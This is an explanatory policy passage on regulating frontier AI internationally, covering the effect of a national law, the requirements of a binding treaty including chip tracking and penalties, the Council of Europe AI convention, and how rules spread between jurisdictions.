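A national law can reduce the risk from frontier AI even if other countries with frontier developers don't adopt the same rules, though some opponents say it would achieve nothing. Suppose American developers create 80% of the world's risk from frontier models and a US law cuts the risk they create by a quarter. The world's total falls by 20%, and foreign developers would have to double the risk they create in response to cancel that reduction. That is possible if American companies move abroad or stop work that foreign rivals take over, but a duty to report incidents or protect model weights gives them little reason to do either.

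Like the objection about China, the claim is much stronger against a moratorium or a tight limit on research. A treaty would matter most for these measures, and they are also the hardest to agree on.

### What a binding agreement would need

Governments would first need a shared threshold for what an international agreement covers. Ministers who met in Seoul in 2024 promised to work on common risk thresholds, but the next summit produced none. A threshold based on training compute would be easier to write than one based on dangerous abilities, but it would need frequent revision.

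Countries that agreed to limit AI training would need a way to catch cheating. In November 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence, published a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to limit training and track AI chips. Chips are worth inspecting because large training runs need so many of them. A cluster of 20,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second reaches 10^26 operations in 58 days. A hidden cluster of 2,000 would need about 19 months, which gives inspectors much longer to find it. But if better algorithms cut the compute needed to a third, the hidden cluster could build an equally capable model in about six months. Inspectors would also struggle to tell research from work for customers, as they would under SB 27.

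Finally, countries that broke the agreement would have to face a penalty. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in ozone-damaging chemicals with countries that stayed out, which gave them a reason to join. An AI treaty could do the same with advanced chips, because a few companies in a few countries make most of them and the machines needed to produce them. That threat would weaken as China built up its own chip industry. Treaties also usually let members leave. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

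An American president would need two-thirds of the Senate to approve a formal treaty, so governments seem unlikely to complete a strict one within the year the UN secretary-general has asked for. An agreement to share warnings about incidents could come much sooner, because it would require little inspection and each country would gain from the others' warnings.

### The Council of Europe convention

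One binding international treaty on AI already exists. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. Countries outside Europe can join, and the United States signed at the start, under President Biden. A country that has signed does not have to carry out the convention until it ratifies it.

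The convention requires governments to ensure that the use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must apply its principles to public authorities and to companies acting on those authorities' behalf. They must also address the risks from other private companies, which include frontier developers in most of their work, but can do so either by applying the convention's obligations or by taking "other appropriate measures".

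The convention therefore places no direct duties on frontier developers. It contains no compute threshold, no requirement to publish a safety framework and no power to stop a model. Governments need not apply it to national security activities. It also generally excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A conference of the member countries reviews how they carry it out, but no new court hears complaints. In Abbott and colleagues' terms, the convention has real obligation but low precision and delegation, as did the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer. Governments could later add a precise protocol on frontier models, as they did for ozone, but the convention does not require them to.

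### How one market's rules reach others

Rules can also spread to other countries without a treaty. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the EU's influence on other countries the "Brussels effect". Companies sometimes apply European rules everywhere because running one version of a product costs less than running two, and foreign legislatures sometimes copy the rules.

CSIS doubts that this explains why frontier laws look so similar. Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a compute threshold before the EU had finished its own, and EU negotiators used it as a benchmark. The same people then worked on several texts in parallel. Bengio publicly supported California's SB 1047 before helping to lead the drafting of the EU code, and the Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani worked on both the code and the report that led to SB 53. CSIS notes that people from the Global South were conspicuously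 absent.

The evidence of copying is better within the United States. After California enacted SB 53, New York's law and a pending Massachusetts bill quickly became more like it, which CSIS calls a possible "lock-in effect". Both became weaker as a result. New York, for example, dropped its ban on releasing models that posed too great a risk. A large state's modest law can therefore weaken stricter proposals elsewhere as well as encourage other states to legislate.

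How much a rule changes companies' behaviour outside its jurisdiction depends on what it regulates. A developer cannot protect a model's weights from theft for Europeans alone, so a European security requirement benefits everyone the theft could harm. A required test also benefits people elsewhere if it leads the developer to fix the model before release. A ban on releasing a model in Europe protects far fewer people, because the company can still offer it elsewhere. GovAI found that companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU, which suggests that they are willing to treat markets differently.
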